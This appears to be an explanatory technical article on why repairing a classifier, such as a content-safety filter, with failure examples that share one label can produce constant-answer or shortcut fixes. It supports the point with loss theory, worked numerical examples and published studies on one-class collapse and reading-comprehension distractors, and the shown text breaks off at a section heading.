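# Model repairs that ignore the input because every failure example shares one label

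## What is a repair set, and why do its examples so often share one label?

Model repair means changing a trained machine-learning model so that it stops making particular mistakes. Developers usually collect examples of the mistakes, label them with the right answers and train the model further on them. This costs less than building a new model, but if all the examples have the same right answer, the model can score perfectly on them by giving that answer to every input.

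A filter that marks messages as harmful or harmless is a classifier, a model that assigns every input to one of a fixed list of classes. The class an example really belongs to is its label. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes a filter of this kind that OpenAI built to flag hateful, violent, sexual and other undesired text. The "safety guard" models examined in *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) judge both what users write to a language model and what the model writes back.

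For each message the filter gives a probability to each of the two labels. Training compares those probabilities with the true labels by means of a loss, a number that grows as the predictions get worse, and adjusts the model's weights (the numbers inside it) to bring the loss down. With the common cross-entropy loss, a message $x$ with label $y$ contributes

$$L = -\log p(y \mid x),$$

which is about 0.1 when the filter gives the correct label a probability of 90% and about 2.3 when it gives it 10%. Training lowers the average of this quantity over all the examples. Fine-tuning is the same procedure on a model that already has some training behind it, usually with far fewer examples. OpenAI's filter was itself the product of fine-tuning, since Markov and colleagues started from a general language model and trained it further on labelled text.

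Suppose the filter has let a few hundred threats through. Its developers gather these messages, label each one "harmful" and fine-tune on them. These labeled messages are the repair set, which is the set of failure examples, with correct answers, that developers use to fix a model by training or editing it. The retained set contains cases the model already handled correctly and must still handle correctly after the repair. The targeted score is the model's performance on the repair set, or on new failures of the same kind.

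*WARP* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses "repair set" and "remain set" in nearly these senses. *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (You, Mo and colleagues, 2025) instead uses "repair set" for a slice of data reserved for repair, which also contains inputs the model gets right.

A degenerate fix is a change that lets a model satisfy the repair set without learning what separates those cases from others. The simplest kind is the constant fix, which makes the model give one answer to every input or come close to doing so. *A Principled Approach to Failure Analysis and Model Repairment* (Henn, Sakamoto and colleagues, 2021) describes this in medical imaging, where a model given failures from a single class could "simply learn to ignore the input images and predict the same class everywhere".

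### The two aims of a repair

You et al., who compared 16 repair methods on image classifiers, define repair as adjusting a model so that it performs correctly on a given set of its mispredictions. A filter that marks every message as harmful meets this definition if the mispredictions were all missed threats. The definition therefore can't cover everything people want from a repair, and researchers generally require more.

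Henn and colleagues want the repaired model to get unseen cases of the same failure type right and to keep its performance on the cases it handled well before. Tanno, Pradier and colleagues (2022), in *Repairing Neural Networks by Leaving the Right Past Behind*, set the same two aims and compare them to those of a medical treatment, which should cure a specific complaint and leave the healthy part as intact as possible. Unseen cases matter because a repaired filter will be used on new messages, not the ones it has already let through.

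The tolerable amount of damage to the healthy part is a choice, which *Repairing Group-Level Errors for DNNs Using Weighted Regularization* (Zhong, Tian and colleagues, 2022) leaves to the user. By default, a repair must cut the targeted error by 25% of its original value and may lower accuracy by up to 1% of its original value. But accuracy only reflects the net effect of new successes and new mistakes, so a model can keep the same accuracy while failing on inputs that people had learned to trust it with.

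You et al. therefore separately count broken cases, or negative flips, which are inputs that the model answered correctly before the repair and wrongly after it. Their example is a doctor who is used to an old diagnostic model and misdiagnoses a patient because the updated model fails where the old one did not. They also cite an interview study in which practitioners gave such side effects as one reason for not adopting repair methods.

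### Where one-label sets come from

In a two-class task, the kind of error determines the correct label. If the filter wrongly marked a message as harmless, the message was harmful, so all misses have the label "harmful". Likewise, all false alarms have the label "harmless". A repair set of misses may include threats, slurs and scams in a dozen languages and still contain only one label. Both labels appear only if the developers mix misses with false alarms, which they often don't do, for several reasons.

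One reason is that the two kinds of error are rarely equally harmful. Tanno and colleagues point out that in some medical applications a false negative (a missed disease) is more harmful than a false positive, and their method begins once someone has chosen a failure type to fix. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) built this asymmetry into their definition of failure. They trained a filter to stop a story-writing model from introducing physical injuries, and counted a catastrophic failure only when the filter passed an injurious text as safe. At their chosen settings, the filter also rejected about a quarter of the harmless texts in their test set. They accepted this because human raters found the filtered stories about as good as unfiltered ones.

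The search for failures is then slanted toward the same label. Ziegler and colleagues paid contractors to write texts that would fool the filter, through an interface that accepted a text only if the filter's injury score fell below 0.05 and the contractor believed the text was injurious. Every submission therefore had the same intended label, but when labellers judged the 1,492 hand-written examples in the training data, they called only 46% injurious. Without this check, every example in the repair set would have had the same label, and many of those labels would have been wrong. Ziegler and colleagues also added their examples to a much larger set of ordinary story excerpts, so their filter never trained on failures alone.

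A search for errors can also turn up only false alarms. Markov and colleagues chose production texts for labelling partly by taking those that the current filter scored above a threshold. Any error among these high-scoring texts is a false alarm, while any error among low-scoring texts is a miss. They also used random sampling and a search for borderline scores, both of which can find both kinds of error. But random sampling is a slow way to find misses when harmful text is rare, and only 3.4% of random samples from their production traffic had any undesired label. Someone who wants many missed threats therefore has to search for them specifically, and the examples found will all share one label.

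Complaints probably produce one-label sets too, though this is inferred from how reporting works, not measured. A person who receives a threat may report it, but nobody reports an ordinary message that arrived as it should. People whose harmless messages disappear may complain about that, if they notice. If a repair uses only one of these two kinds of complaint, all its examples share one label.

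A team that starts with a mix of failures may still separate them by type before repairing anything. Henn and colleagues recommend this, and they tested an automatic way to do it on a model that classified images of colorectal tissue as benign or malignant. For each failure, they computed the gradient of the loss, which gives the direction the weights would have to move to correct it, and they grouped failures with similar gradients. False positives and false negatives mostly ended up in separate groups. This is unsurprising, because correcting a false positive and correcting a false negative push the model's output in opposite directions.

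Fine-tuning on a single type of failure gave accuracies between 0.92 and 1.00 on new failures of that type, whereas fine-tuning on all the failures unsorted gave between 0.40 and 0.87. This advantage seems unlikely to come only from the model learning to give a constant answer, because most of it remained when Henn and colleagues mixed in images that the model had previously classified correctly.

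Another result from Henn and colleagues shows that a successful repair of one failure type can score much like a constant answer. They also tried sorting failures crudely, into false positives and false negatives. A model fine-tuned on one of the two averaged 0.74 on new failures of the same kind. The gap between that score and its score on the other kind was also 0.74, which implies that it got almost none of the other kind right. A repair that always gave the same answer would score 1 on the kind it was trained on and 0 on the other. In these tests, they stopped fine-tuning once accuracy on previously correct cases fell below 0.9, and they give the risk of a constant answer as their reason for this rule.

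With more than two classes, failures don't have to share a label. A random sample of an image classifier's errors will contain cats, ships and frogs. But one-label sets still arise because of how people describe errors. Sohn, Kang and Yoo (2019), in *Search Based Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, define a single fault as one label mistaken for another. The most frequent fault they found on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten classes, was a cat mistaken for a dog. In a repair set for that fault alone, every correct label is "cat".

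Zhong and colleagues study the same confusion but define it in both directions, as the average of the chance that a cat is classified as a dog and the chance that a dog is classified as a cat. In their classifier this average was 8.1%, compared with 2.5% for the next most confused pair of classes. Failures gathered under their definition have two labels, so the same weakness in the same kind of classifier can yield a one-label or two-label set, depending on whether the definition covers one direction of the mistake or both.

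Published tests of repair methods don't always use failures that all share one label. Hsu and colleagues, for instance, drew their repair set from texts that six kinds of attack had altered to fool a classifier, and those failures need not share a label. A method that does well on such a set could still produce a constant fix when every failure is a missed threat.

### Memorising and forgetting

People easily confuse degenerate fixes with two other fine-tuning problems. One is memorisation, where a model can learn the individual failures, including their accidental details, and remain as bad as before on anything new. Hsu and colleagues saw something like this when they fine-tuned full layers of a language classifier. The model got 100% of the repair set right but generalised worse to unseen attacks than with any other method they compared. They attribute such results to overfitting on small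 repair sets. Markov and colleagues found weaker signs of memorisation in OpenAI's filter. They deleted words from training texts for as long as the filter's score stayed high. A few of the remaining fragments were long and close to the original, which suggested that the filter had memorised those texts.

A constant fix gives every input the same answer, so it also works on new failures of the same kind. A filter that answers "harmful" to everything catches every threat it used to miss, including threats written after the repair. The standard precaution against memorising is to hold some failures back from training and test on them, but a constant fix scores very well on that test.

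The other problem is general forgetting, in which a model loses existing abilities because fine-tuning alters weights they depended on. This can happen without a repair set or a shared label. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026) isolates those conditions by fine-tuning three families of guard models on 2,000 randomly chosen examples of ordinary instruction-following, to imitate a harmless adaptation to a new domain. If a guard model then gets worse at recognising harm, a lopsided set of corrected verdicts can't be the cause.

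For the filter fine-tuned on missed threats, the outcomes would differ roughly as follows.

| Outcome | Threats in the repair set | New threats of the kind it used to miss | Harmless messages it used to pass | Harmful messages it used to catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real repair | Caught | Mostly caught | Still passed | Still caught |
| Constant fix | Caught | Caught | Blocked | Still caught |
| Memorising | Caught | Mostly missed | Mostly still passed | Mostly still caught |
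| General forgetting | Uncertain | Uncertain | Some blocked | Some missed |

A single round of fine-tuning can easily produce a mix of these pure cases, such as a filter that has memorised some of the threats and has also become more likely to label everything else "harmful".

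## Why can a model fix a one-label set without reading its input?

A person who had never seen the messages in a repair set of missed threats could still label all of them correctly. Information theory makes this precise. The entropy $H(Y)$ measures how uncertain a label $Y$ is before anyone looks at the message $X$, and $H(Y \mid X)$ measures how uncertain it remains afterwards. The difference is the mutual information,

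$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X),$$

which can't be larger than $H(Y)$. When every label is "harmful", $H(Y)$ is zero, so $I(X;Y)$ is zero too, whatever the messages contain.

These quantities also determine the lowest cross-entropy loss a model can reach. A model that ignores the message can reach an average loss of $H(Y)$ at best, by giving each label a probability equal to its share of the set. A model that makes the best possible use of the message reaches $H(Y \mid X)$. Reading the message can therefore lower the average loss by at most $I(X;Y)$. With natural logarithms, this maximum reduction is 0.69 for a set that is half harmful and half harmless, 0.33 if one message in ten is harmless, and 0.06 if there is one harmless message for every hundred harmful ones. It is zero for a set that contains only misses. On that set, a filter that gives "harmful" a probability of 99.9% for every input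 has an average loss of 0.001, and raising the probability further can bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero.

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2020) likewise state in *HRN* that ordinary supervised learning needs at least two classes of data.

This doesn't prove that training will produce a constant fix. A filter that has learned to recognise the threats also has a loss near zero, so the loss on the repair set doesn't show which one training has produced. The filter already reads its messages when the repair begins, and reading them neither lowers nor raises the loss. The outcome depends on the path training takes from the old weights.

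### One training step

Logistic regression is the simplest classifier in which to follow that route. It describes a message by $d$ numbers called features, $x_1, \dots, x_d$ (how often a certain word occurs, for instance), and computes

$$z = b + w_1 x_1 + \dots + w_d x_d, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

Here $z$ is the logit, the score for "harmful", and $p$ is the corresponding probability. When the logit is above 0, the probability is above 50% and the filter flags the message. The bias term $b$ is the part of the logit that doesn't depend on the input.

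Write $y = 1$ for harmful and $y = 0$ for harmless. The loss on one message is $-y \log p - (1-y)\log(1-p)$, and its derivative with respect to the logit works out to $p - y$. Since $b$ enters the logit with a factor of 1 and $w_j$ with a factor of $x_j$, the gradients of the loss summed over $n$ messages are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial b} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} (p_i - y_i), \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial w_j} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} (p_i - y_i)\, x_{ij}.$$

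In a repair set of misses, every $y_i$ is 1, so the terms in the bias gradient are all negative and don't cancel. The old filter gave each of these messages a probability below 50%, so each term is below $-0.5$ and their sum is below $-n/2$. Training moves against the gradient, so the bias goes up.

The gradient for a weight sums the same terms, each multiplied by the feature's value. If the feature is centred (it averages zero over the set) and its sign is unrelated to the size of the filter's error on each message, the positive and negative terms mostly cancel, and the remaining sum typically grows with $\sqrt{n}$. With 400 misses, a probability of 0.3 for the correct label on each, and a feature with a standard deviation of 1, the size of the bias gradient is 280 and that of a typical weight gradient is about 14.

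With the usual averaged loss, the bias gradient is 0.7 however many misses the developers collect, while the typical weight gradient shrinks as the set grows, because the accidental differences between messages average out. Collecting more misses of the same label therefore makes each step, if anything, closer to a pure shift. Schraudolph and Sejnowski, who worked out step sizes for this kind of batch training in 1995, assumed that errors average to zero. A one-label set violates that assumption because all its errors have the same sign.

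The cancellation fails for any feature that all the misses share. If all 400 messages contain the same slang word, that feature equals 1 for every message, so its weight gets the same gradient as the bias and the two rise together. The increase in the weight may be part of a real repair, if the word is what makes the messages threatening, or it may be an accident of how the developers collected them.

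Comparing the bias with one weight at a time also understates what the weights can do, since a model has many of them. One step with learning rate $\eta$ (the factor that sets the step size) changes the logit of any message $x$ by

$$\Delta z(x) = \eta \sum_{i=1}^{n} (1 - p_i)\,(1 + x \cdot x_i),$$

where $x \cdot x_i$ multiplies the two messages' features pairwise and adds up the products, so it is large when the messages resemble each other. The 1 in the bracket comes from the bias and is the same for every message in the world. With centred features, the products average out to about zero for an unrelated message. But a message in the repair set also gets compared with itself, which contributes about $d$. If $d$ is much larger than $n$, the weights can raise the logits of the repair messages one by one, and the result looks more like memorisation than like a constant fix.

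So for centred features, a shift is more likely when there are many misses and few features, which is unusual in a large network. But a network's internal features are rarely centred, which makes a shift more likely again. Many networks use ReLU units, which output zero or a positive number, so their average is above zero. The products $x \cdot x_i$ then have a common positive part for all pairs of messages. With 512 features that have an average of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.6, the common part is $512 \times 0.4^2$, or about 82, so the weights together push up all logits about 82 times as hard as the bias does. With 16 misses, the push that all messages share is about seven times the push specific to one repair message. These numbers are made up but not extreme. Hu and colleagues describe the same effect for raw inputs, where feature values that are all positive make all the parameters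 positive, and they subtract each input's mean to prevent it.

### A thousand messages

A small example shows how a shift lowers accuracy. Of 1,000 messages, 100 are harmful and 900 harmless. The old filter's logits are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and their mean is 1 for harmful messages and −2 for harmless ones. The filter flags every message with a logit above 0, so it misses about 16 harmful messages and wrongly flags about 20 harmless ones, for an accuracy of 96.4%.

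The developers now fine-tune on the 16 misses. The lowest of 100 harmful logits is, on average, about 2.5 standard deviations below the mean, at roughly −1.5. Raising the bias by 1.6 therefore brings nearly every miss above 0, but it also raises the logit of every harmless message by 1.6.

| Increase in the bias | Misses | False alarms | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 20 | 96.4% |
| 0.5 | 7 | 60 | 93.3% |
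| 1.0 | 2 | 143 | 85.5% |
| 1.6 | 0 or 1 | 310 | 68.9% |
| 3.0 | 0 | 757 | 24.3% |
| 5.0 | 0 | 899 | 10.1% |

At 1.6 the repair has fixed about 15 messages and broken about 290. The share of flagged messages that are harmful has fallen from four in five to one in four. The filter still ranks the messages in the same order, so correcting the bias later could undo this particular damage.

The shift adds this many false alarms for each miss it fixes partly because harmless messages are nine times as common, and partly because it moves the boundary towards where they are densest. The first half-point of bias fixes nine misses and adds 40 false alarms. Raising the bias from 1.0 to 1.6 fixes about two more misses and adds another 167 false alarms.

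Nothing in the loss stops training at a shift of 1.6. The filter then gives the 16 messages an average probability of roughly 75%, which leaves an average loss of about 0.3. The gradient shrinks as the probabilities approach 1 but never changes sign, so further training keeps increasing the shift. If training changes only the bias, with a learning rate of 0.1 on the averaged loss, the shift takes about 40 steps to reach 1.6 and more than 800 to reach 5.

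If the set also included the 20 false alarms, the bias would instead start by moving down very slightly, because the misses initially contribute about −10 to the bias gradient and the false alarms about +12.

### What happens to networks trained on one class

Formal results on this problem come mostly from anomaly detection, where a model sees only normal examples in training and must later pick out abnormal ones. *Deep One-Class Classification* (Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues, 2018) introduced Deep SVDD, which trains a network to map inputs to points with the smallest possible average squared distance from a chosen centre $c$. After training, an input's distance from $c$ is its anomaly score. A network that sends every input to $c$ has a distance of zero on all the training data, but it also gives every anomaly a score of zero. Ruff and colleagues call this hypersphere collapse and prove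 that it can happen in several ways.

If all the weights are zero, the network gives the same output for every input. If $c$ equals that output, or if training can move $c$ there, this useless network is an optimal solution. Ruff and colleagues therefore fix $c$ at the network's average output before this training starts.

A bias term in any hidden layer also lets the network output $c$ for every input. Setting that layer's weights to zero makes its output depend only on its bias, and the later layers can turn this constant into $c$. The proof ignores the method's small penalty on large weights. The remedy is to remove all bias terms from the network.

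Even that isn't enough if the network uses units with bounded outputs, such as sigmoids. If some feature is positive for every input, a large enough weight on it drives the unit close to its upper limit every time. The unit's output is then nearly constant, so it acts like a bias term for the next layer. Ruff and colleagues recommend unbounded units such as ReLU for this reason.

The Deep SVDD results don't carry over unchanged to repairing a filter, because the loss is different. Under cross-entropy, zero weights and no bias give a logit of 0 and a loss of 0.69 on every message, so they don't solve the task. The other two routes do carry over, since a constant that can reach $c$ can also reach a large logit. A constant fix is also easier to reach than collapse in Deep SVDD, because the logits only have to be on the same side of zero, not identical. Choosing ReLU units doesn't protect a filter,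 because a ReLU unit that is always positive, with a large weight on it, can flag every message even though its output varies.

*On Uniformly Scaling Flows* (2025) replaces the Deep SVDD network with an invertible one. An invertible network can't send two inputs to one point, so this kind of collapse is impossible, though such networks can distort the space in a related, damaging way. The network could also still send every message to the same side of a boundary.

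Preventing collapse also doesn't guarantee that a network learns anything useful. Ruff and colleagues trained Deep SVDD, with all their precautions against collapse, on one class of images at a time and measured how often a random anomaly scored higher than a random normal image. A constant score gets 50%. On handwritten digits, the simpler version of the method got between 88.5% and 99.7%. On CIFAR-10, it ranged from 75.9% for ships down to 50.8% for birds, so the network learned almost nothing that distinguishes birds from other images, even though it couldn't collapse to a constant.

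*A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (2020) identifies preventing a constant output as a recurring question, and *Interpretable Maximum Margin Deep Anomaly Detection* (2026) still lists this collapse first among the deficiencies of Deep SVDD. *Simple and Effective Prevention of Mode Collapse in Deep One-Class Classification* (2020) adds terms to the loss, including one based on injected noise, so that developers can keep bias terms and bounded units.

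Hu and colleagues' method is closer to repairing a filter. Their network has a single logit, and the first part of their loss is the cross-entropy on examples that all have the label 1. They expect that minimising this part alone could saturate the probability at 1 for every input. It could also increase the weights on whichever features happen to have high values, because there is no other class from which to learn which features matter. They therefore penalise the gradient of the logit with respect to the input, which is large when small changes in the input change the logit a lot.

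*Improving State-of-the-Art in One-Class Classification by Leveraging Unlabeled Data* (2022) credits this penalty with preventing collapse into a constant solution. That can only be true if the network has no easy way to produce a constant. A logit that is the same for every input has zero gradient with respect to the input, so it incurs no penalty, and a free bias term could bring the whole loss as close to zero as before. The formulas in *HRN* contain no bias term. Adding the penalty when fine-tuning an ordinary filter with biases might push training further toward the constant fix.

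Classifiers with many classes can collapse as well. *Federated Learning with Only Positive Labels* (Yu, Rawat and colleagues, 2020) studies a setting in which many users train one shared model without exchanging data, and each user has examples of only one class. Face recognition on phones is the typical case, since each phone holds pictures of its owner. The model turns each input into a vector, keeps a vector for each class, and chooses the class whose vector is closest. Training normally moves an input's vector towards the vector of its own class and away from the others. When each user has only one class, training only moves vectors together, and Yu and colleagues argue that all the vectors then end up at the same point, whatever the loss function.

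In their tests on CIFAR-10, training with only the pull gave accuracies of 9.8% and 10.7% with two sizes of network, about what guessing among ten classes would give. Training with all labels gave 92.4% and 88.4%. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, accuracy was about 1% with only the pull and 68–70% with all labels.

Their own remedy leaves the users' training alone and has the central server push the class vectors apart after each round. This raised CIFAR-10 accuracy to 92.4% and 86.3%. Freezing the class vectors at random starting values did nearly as well there (92.1% and 83.3%), because ten random vectors in a 64-dimensional space already point in quite different directions. Freezing worked less well with more classes. On a set of Amazon products with 13,330 labels, it gave 64.1%, against 92.1% for the server's method. *Federated Learning with Only Positive Labels by Exploring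 Label Correlations* (2024) keeps the same division of work, with users pulling and the server pushing.

These remedies work because the users together have examples of every class. If one user pulls cats towards the cat vector and another pulls dogs towards the dog vector, and the two vectors stay apart, the shared network has to distinguish cats from dogs. A developer with a one-label repair set is like a single user, because even when the class vectors are frozen and far apart, the network can still fit every example by sending all inputs to the "harmful" vector.

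### Why the constant answer comes early

Later theory suggests that networks tend to learn a constant answer first even when the labels vary. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) introduced the term "optimal constant solution" for the best prediction a network can make without seeing the input. For squared error, this is the average label. Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues found in *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans* (2024) that networks move towards this solution at the start of training and only later respond differently to different inputs. They saw this pattern in simple linear networks, image networks and people trained over three days on a task about planets and plants.

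The reason has been proved for linear networks. Such a network learns separate patterns at different speeds, and under certain symmetry conditions it learns the pattern linking the average input to the average label fastest. A bias term strengthens this pattern even if it starts at zero, because what matters is how quickly the bias can change. A bias in the output layer acts immediately, while one in the input layer has a weak effect at first because it passes through weights that are still small.

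In ordinary training, the network first learns the constant solution, then moves past it because its remaining errors depend on the input. In a one-label set, the average label is the correct label for every example, so the network has nothing left to learn after the first stage. This conclusion is inferred from the theory; Rubruck and colleagues did not test it. They trained networks from scratch, mostly with squared error, whereas a repair starts from a network with large, useful weights.

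Massion, Makhlouf and Massart (2026) find something similar for the end of training in *The role of class encoding in neural collapse*. In a simplified model with squared error, they show that the final layer's bias centres the labels, so the features only have to account for differences from the average label. If every example has the same label, there are no differences for the features to account for.

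A few examples with the other label may not get the network out of the constant stage quickly. In *When majority rules, minority loses*, Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025) prove that when one group in the data is much larger than the other, each solution for the full data has a close neighbour that fits the majority alone, and that training can linger near this neighbour because the gradients there are tiny. In one of their experiments, with two classes of CIFAR images and a minority of about 3%, a network needed 469 passes through the data, far more than most repairs use, to get from the majority's solution to the full one, even though the weights of the two solutions differed by only 0.6%.

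### What slows the collapse, and why freezing the bias doesn't rule it out

Small learning rates and few steps limit how far the bias can move. With plain gradient descent on the averaged loss, each step raises the bias by less than the learning rate, since no example can contribute more than 1 to the average. A hundred steps at a rate of 0.001 can therefore shift it by at most 0.1. In the thousand-message example, a shift of 0.1 fixes only about two of the 16 misses, so the limit protects the harmless messages mainly because it prevents the repair. The limit also doesn't apply to the other weights, which could add a much larger shift shared by all inputs if the features aren't centred.

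The choice of optimiser also affects the bias term's advantage. Adam, a very common optimiser, divides each gradient by a running estimate of its size, so parameters with small gradients can move about as fast as those with large ones. This removes much of the advantage when each step uses the whole set. Some of it returns with small random batches, because the bias gradient has the same sign in every batch, while the weight gradients often change sign.

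One-class methods that start from a trained network limit how much training changes it. *OCFormer* (2022) describes one of them, PANDA, as relying on early stopping and on elastic regularisation, which penalises changes to the weights. These limits can keep the model near its old behaviour, but the constant solution still has the lowest loss on the repair set, or is tied for lowest, and training keeps moving towards it if the limits are weak.

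In logistic regression, freezing the final bias can be a more direct solution. If the features average zero over ordinary traffic, no change in the weights can alter the average logit. In the thousand-message example, that average stays at −1.7 with the bias frozen, so the filter can't flag everything, however long it trains.

This protection depends on the features staying centred, and in a deep network they may not. Fine-tuning also changes the earlier layers that produce the last layer's features. If one of those layers has a bias, training can use it to raise a feature for all messages, and the last layer can turn that increase into a higher logit. The proof by Ruff and colleagues needs only one hidden bias term. Removing every bias still leaves saturated units and features that were never centred, like the 512 above, where the final bias accounted for about one part in 83 of the common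 push.

Rubruck and colleagues trained image networks without any bias terms on handwritten digits, and the networks still moved towards the constant solution early in training. The images resemble one another, partly because most of each image is background, and the networks used that resemblance in place of a bias. The tendency disappeared when the researchers placed each class in its own region of a larger image, which removed the correlations between classes. Messages to a language-model filter probably resemble one another in the same way, since developers usually wrap each in identical instructions. The network can use its response to those instructions as a bias, whatever the message contains.

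Also freezing all the earlier layers and centring their output would restore the protection, but the repair could then only reweight the old filter's existing features. That may not be enough if the filter missed the threats because it had no feature for them.

Adding an example with the other label changes the optimum. *HyperCore* (2025), a method for choosing representative training data, uses a loss that becomes infinite for a collapsed network, which gives every input the same output, as soon as a batch contains one example from outside the class. Cross-entropy penalizes a constant answer much less. With 100 threats and one harmless message, the best constant answer is a logit of about 4.6, which still flags everything and has an average loss of only 0.06. The harmless message prevents the constant answer from getting a perfect score, but how much the model can lower its loss by reading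 the input depends on how many such examples the developers keep and how heavily they weight them.

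## What if the labels vary but every failure shares some other feature?

Mixing misses with false alarms rules out a constant fix, but the failures may still share another feature. A shared-feature shortcut is a degenerate fix that reacts to a feature common to the whole repair set but irrelevant to the correct answer.

Suppose every failure came from one gaming forum, which adds the same signature line to each message. Some are threats the filter missed and others are jokes it wrongly flagged, so the set has both labels and the signature doesn't predict which is correct. But the task has only two classes and the filter was wrong about all of these messages, so a filter that reverses its old answer whenever the signature is present gets the whole repair set right. Reversing the old answer on every input, called an inverted fix, would also get the repair set right, but it would fail on every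 retained case.

To state the condition generally, let $f$ be the old model, let $s(x)$ be 1 if input $x$ has the shared feature and 0 if it doesn't, and let $c$ be a crude correction such as "always harmful" or "the opposite of $f(x)$". The shortcut is

$$g(x) = \begin{cases} c(x) & \text{if } s(x) = 1,\\ f(x) & \text{if } s(x) = 0. \end{cases}$$

A repair that uses $c$ on examples with the feature and $f$ on the rest does as well as the real rule on the training data if $c$ is right about every example with the feature and $f$ is right about every example without it. When all the failures have the feature, the repair set has no examples that test the condition on $f$. A constant $c$ meets the other condition if the failures share a label, and a $c$ that reverses $f$'s answer meets it if there are two classes.

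A retained case penalizes the shortcut only if it has the feature and $c$ gets it wrong. If 20 of 10,000 retained messages come from the forum, reversing the answers on those 20 lowers retained accuracy by 0.2 percentage points. So a repair can rely entirely on a feature that all the failures share, and if that feature is rare elsewhere, retained accuracy will barely drop.

### One filled cell

The shortcut is easiest to learn when the failures share both a label and a feature, as with the 400 missed threats that all contained the same slang word.

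| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Slang word present | 400 | 0 |
| Slang word absent | 0 | 0 |

A filter can fit this table by flagging everything, by flagging messages with the word, or by flagging threats. Adding harmless messages without the word rules out flagging everything, but it also makes the word a perfect predictor of the label. Adding threats without the word changes little if the old filter already catches them, because the repaired filter can keep catching them the same way. Only harmless messages that contain the word conflict with the shortcut of flagging every message with the word. A harmless message and a threat that both contain the word form a contrast pair, two inputs that share a surface feature but have different correct answers. Such pairs are also useful as tests.

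In logistic regression, the harmless messages that lack the word push down the bias but not the word's weight, because the feature is 0 for them. Adding them therefore moves the fix from the bias to the word's weight.

Suppose the 16 misses in the earlier example of a thousand messages share a word that none of the other 984 contain. Raising that word's weight by 3 fixes nearly all 16 and doesn't change the other results, so accuracy rises from 96.4% to about 98%. But the filter would flag about 84% of new harmless messages that contain the word. Testing on the original thousand messages can't detect this problem, since none of the harmless ones contain the word. Cue words that trigger refusals in language models can arise in a similar way.

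Training may favour the word, even though the real rule would also fit, because relying on the word requires less memorising. Wong (2022), in a set of course notes called *Interventions*, explains this argument, which Sagawa and colleagues made about models with many more parameters than they need. A model that relies on an irrelevant feature has to memorise the examples where that feature misleads. A model that relies on the relevant feature has to memorise the examples where that feature is too noisy, and there may be more of these if the relevant feature is the noisier of the two. Memorising takes larger weights, and training tends towards solutions with small weights. With only one cell filled, the irrelevant feature never misleads, so a model that relies on it has nothing to memorise. The relevant feature is probably also unusually noisy in a repair set, because the old model got all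 these examples wrong.

### Distractors at the end of a paragraph

The best-known early case comes from reading comprehension. In the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD), a model answers questions about a Wikipedia paragraph by selecting text from it. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) added a misleading sentence, or distractor, to the end of each paragraph. One question asked which quarterback was 38 years old in Super Bowl XXXIII. A model changed its answer from the correct "John Elway" to "Jeff Dean" after the researchers added a distractor about a quarterback named Jeff Dean who had the number 37 in "Champ Bowl XXXIV".

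Across sixteen models, the average F1 score, which measures word overlap between an answer and the correct one, fell from 75.4 to 36.4. When people answered the questions, a randomly chosen distractor lowered their score by only 3.4 points.

Jia and Liang generated the distractors by rule. They changed names, numbers and adjectives in the question, took a fake answer from a list with one entry for each of 26 answer types, and combined the two into a statement. Crowdworkers corrected the grammar of the test distractors. For training, Jia and Liang skipped that costly step and added one uncorrected distractor to each paragraph. They then trained the BiDAF model from scratch on both the original and altered paragraphs.

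The correct answers in this data were as varied as in the original, so giving the same answer every time would not work. But the distractor was always the last sentence, and its fake answer always came from the same list. Jia and Liang also tested the model on distractors that came first and used new fake answers, such as "Charles Babbage" for a person where the training data had "Jeff Dean". The retrained model scored 70.4 on the old format, up from 34.8 for a model trained without distractors. On the new format it scored 39.2, up from 34.3, so only about a seventh of the improvement carried over. Jia and Liang suspected that the model had learned to ignore the last sentence and reject the usual fake answers.

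Wang and Bansal (2018), in *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training*, repeated the experiment with a stronger model and tried to fix the problem by putting the distractor at a random position and drawing each fake answer from all the training answers of the right type. Altered paragraphs made up 20% of the training data. The table gives F1 scores from both studies.

| Study and training data | Ordinary paragraphs | Distractor last | Distractor first, new fake answers |
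|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and Liang, original only | 75.8 | 34.8 | 34.3 |
| Jia and Liang, distractors last | 75.1 | 70.4 | 39.2 |
| Wang and Bansal, original only | 84.7 | 42.5 | 42.0 |
| Wang and Bansal, distractors last | 83.8 | 79.6 | 46.9 |
| Wang and Bansal, varied distractors | 83.5 | 77.0 | 77.1 |

The model trained with varied distractors did equally well on both formats, but on the old format it scored 2.6 points lower than the model trained only with distractors placed at the end. Anyone who tested only on the old format would have chosen the worse model. Testing on ordinary paragraphs wouldn't have corrected the choice, because the two models scored nearly the same on them.

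Wang and Bansal also tested the distractor's position and its fake answers separately. A model whose training distractors always came last scored 79.5 when the test distractor was last and 52.0 when it was first. A model whose training distractors always came first scored 79.8 when the test distractor was first and 60.2 when it was last. Changing the fake answers lowered the score much less, by 3.7 points after training on the fixed list and 0.4 after training on varied answers. Position therefore seems to explain most of the original failure.

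Even in the varied training data, every distractor was a single sentence built by similar rules. The tests used the same kind of sentence, so they don't measure how the model would handle a distractor that a person wrote from scratch.

Varying the data may also not be enough if the model lacks the information it needs to learn the real rule. Many distractors replaced a word with its antonym, and Wang and Bansal argue that the word representations models use do a poor job of distinguishing the two. They therefore marked each word in the question or paragraph that had a synonym or antonym in the other. This raised the score from 77.0 to 78.9 when the distractor came last, and removed most of the small drop in score on ordinary paragraphs. Without distractors in the training data, the marks also raised the score by about two points, but only to 44.6.

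### Blond men in CelebA

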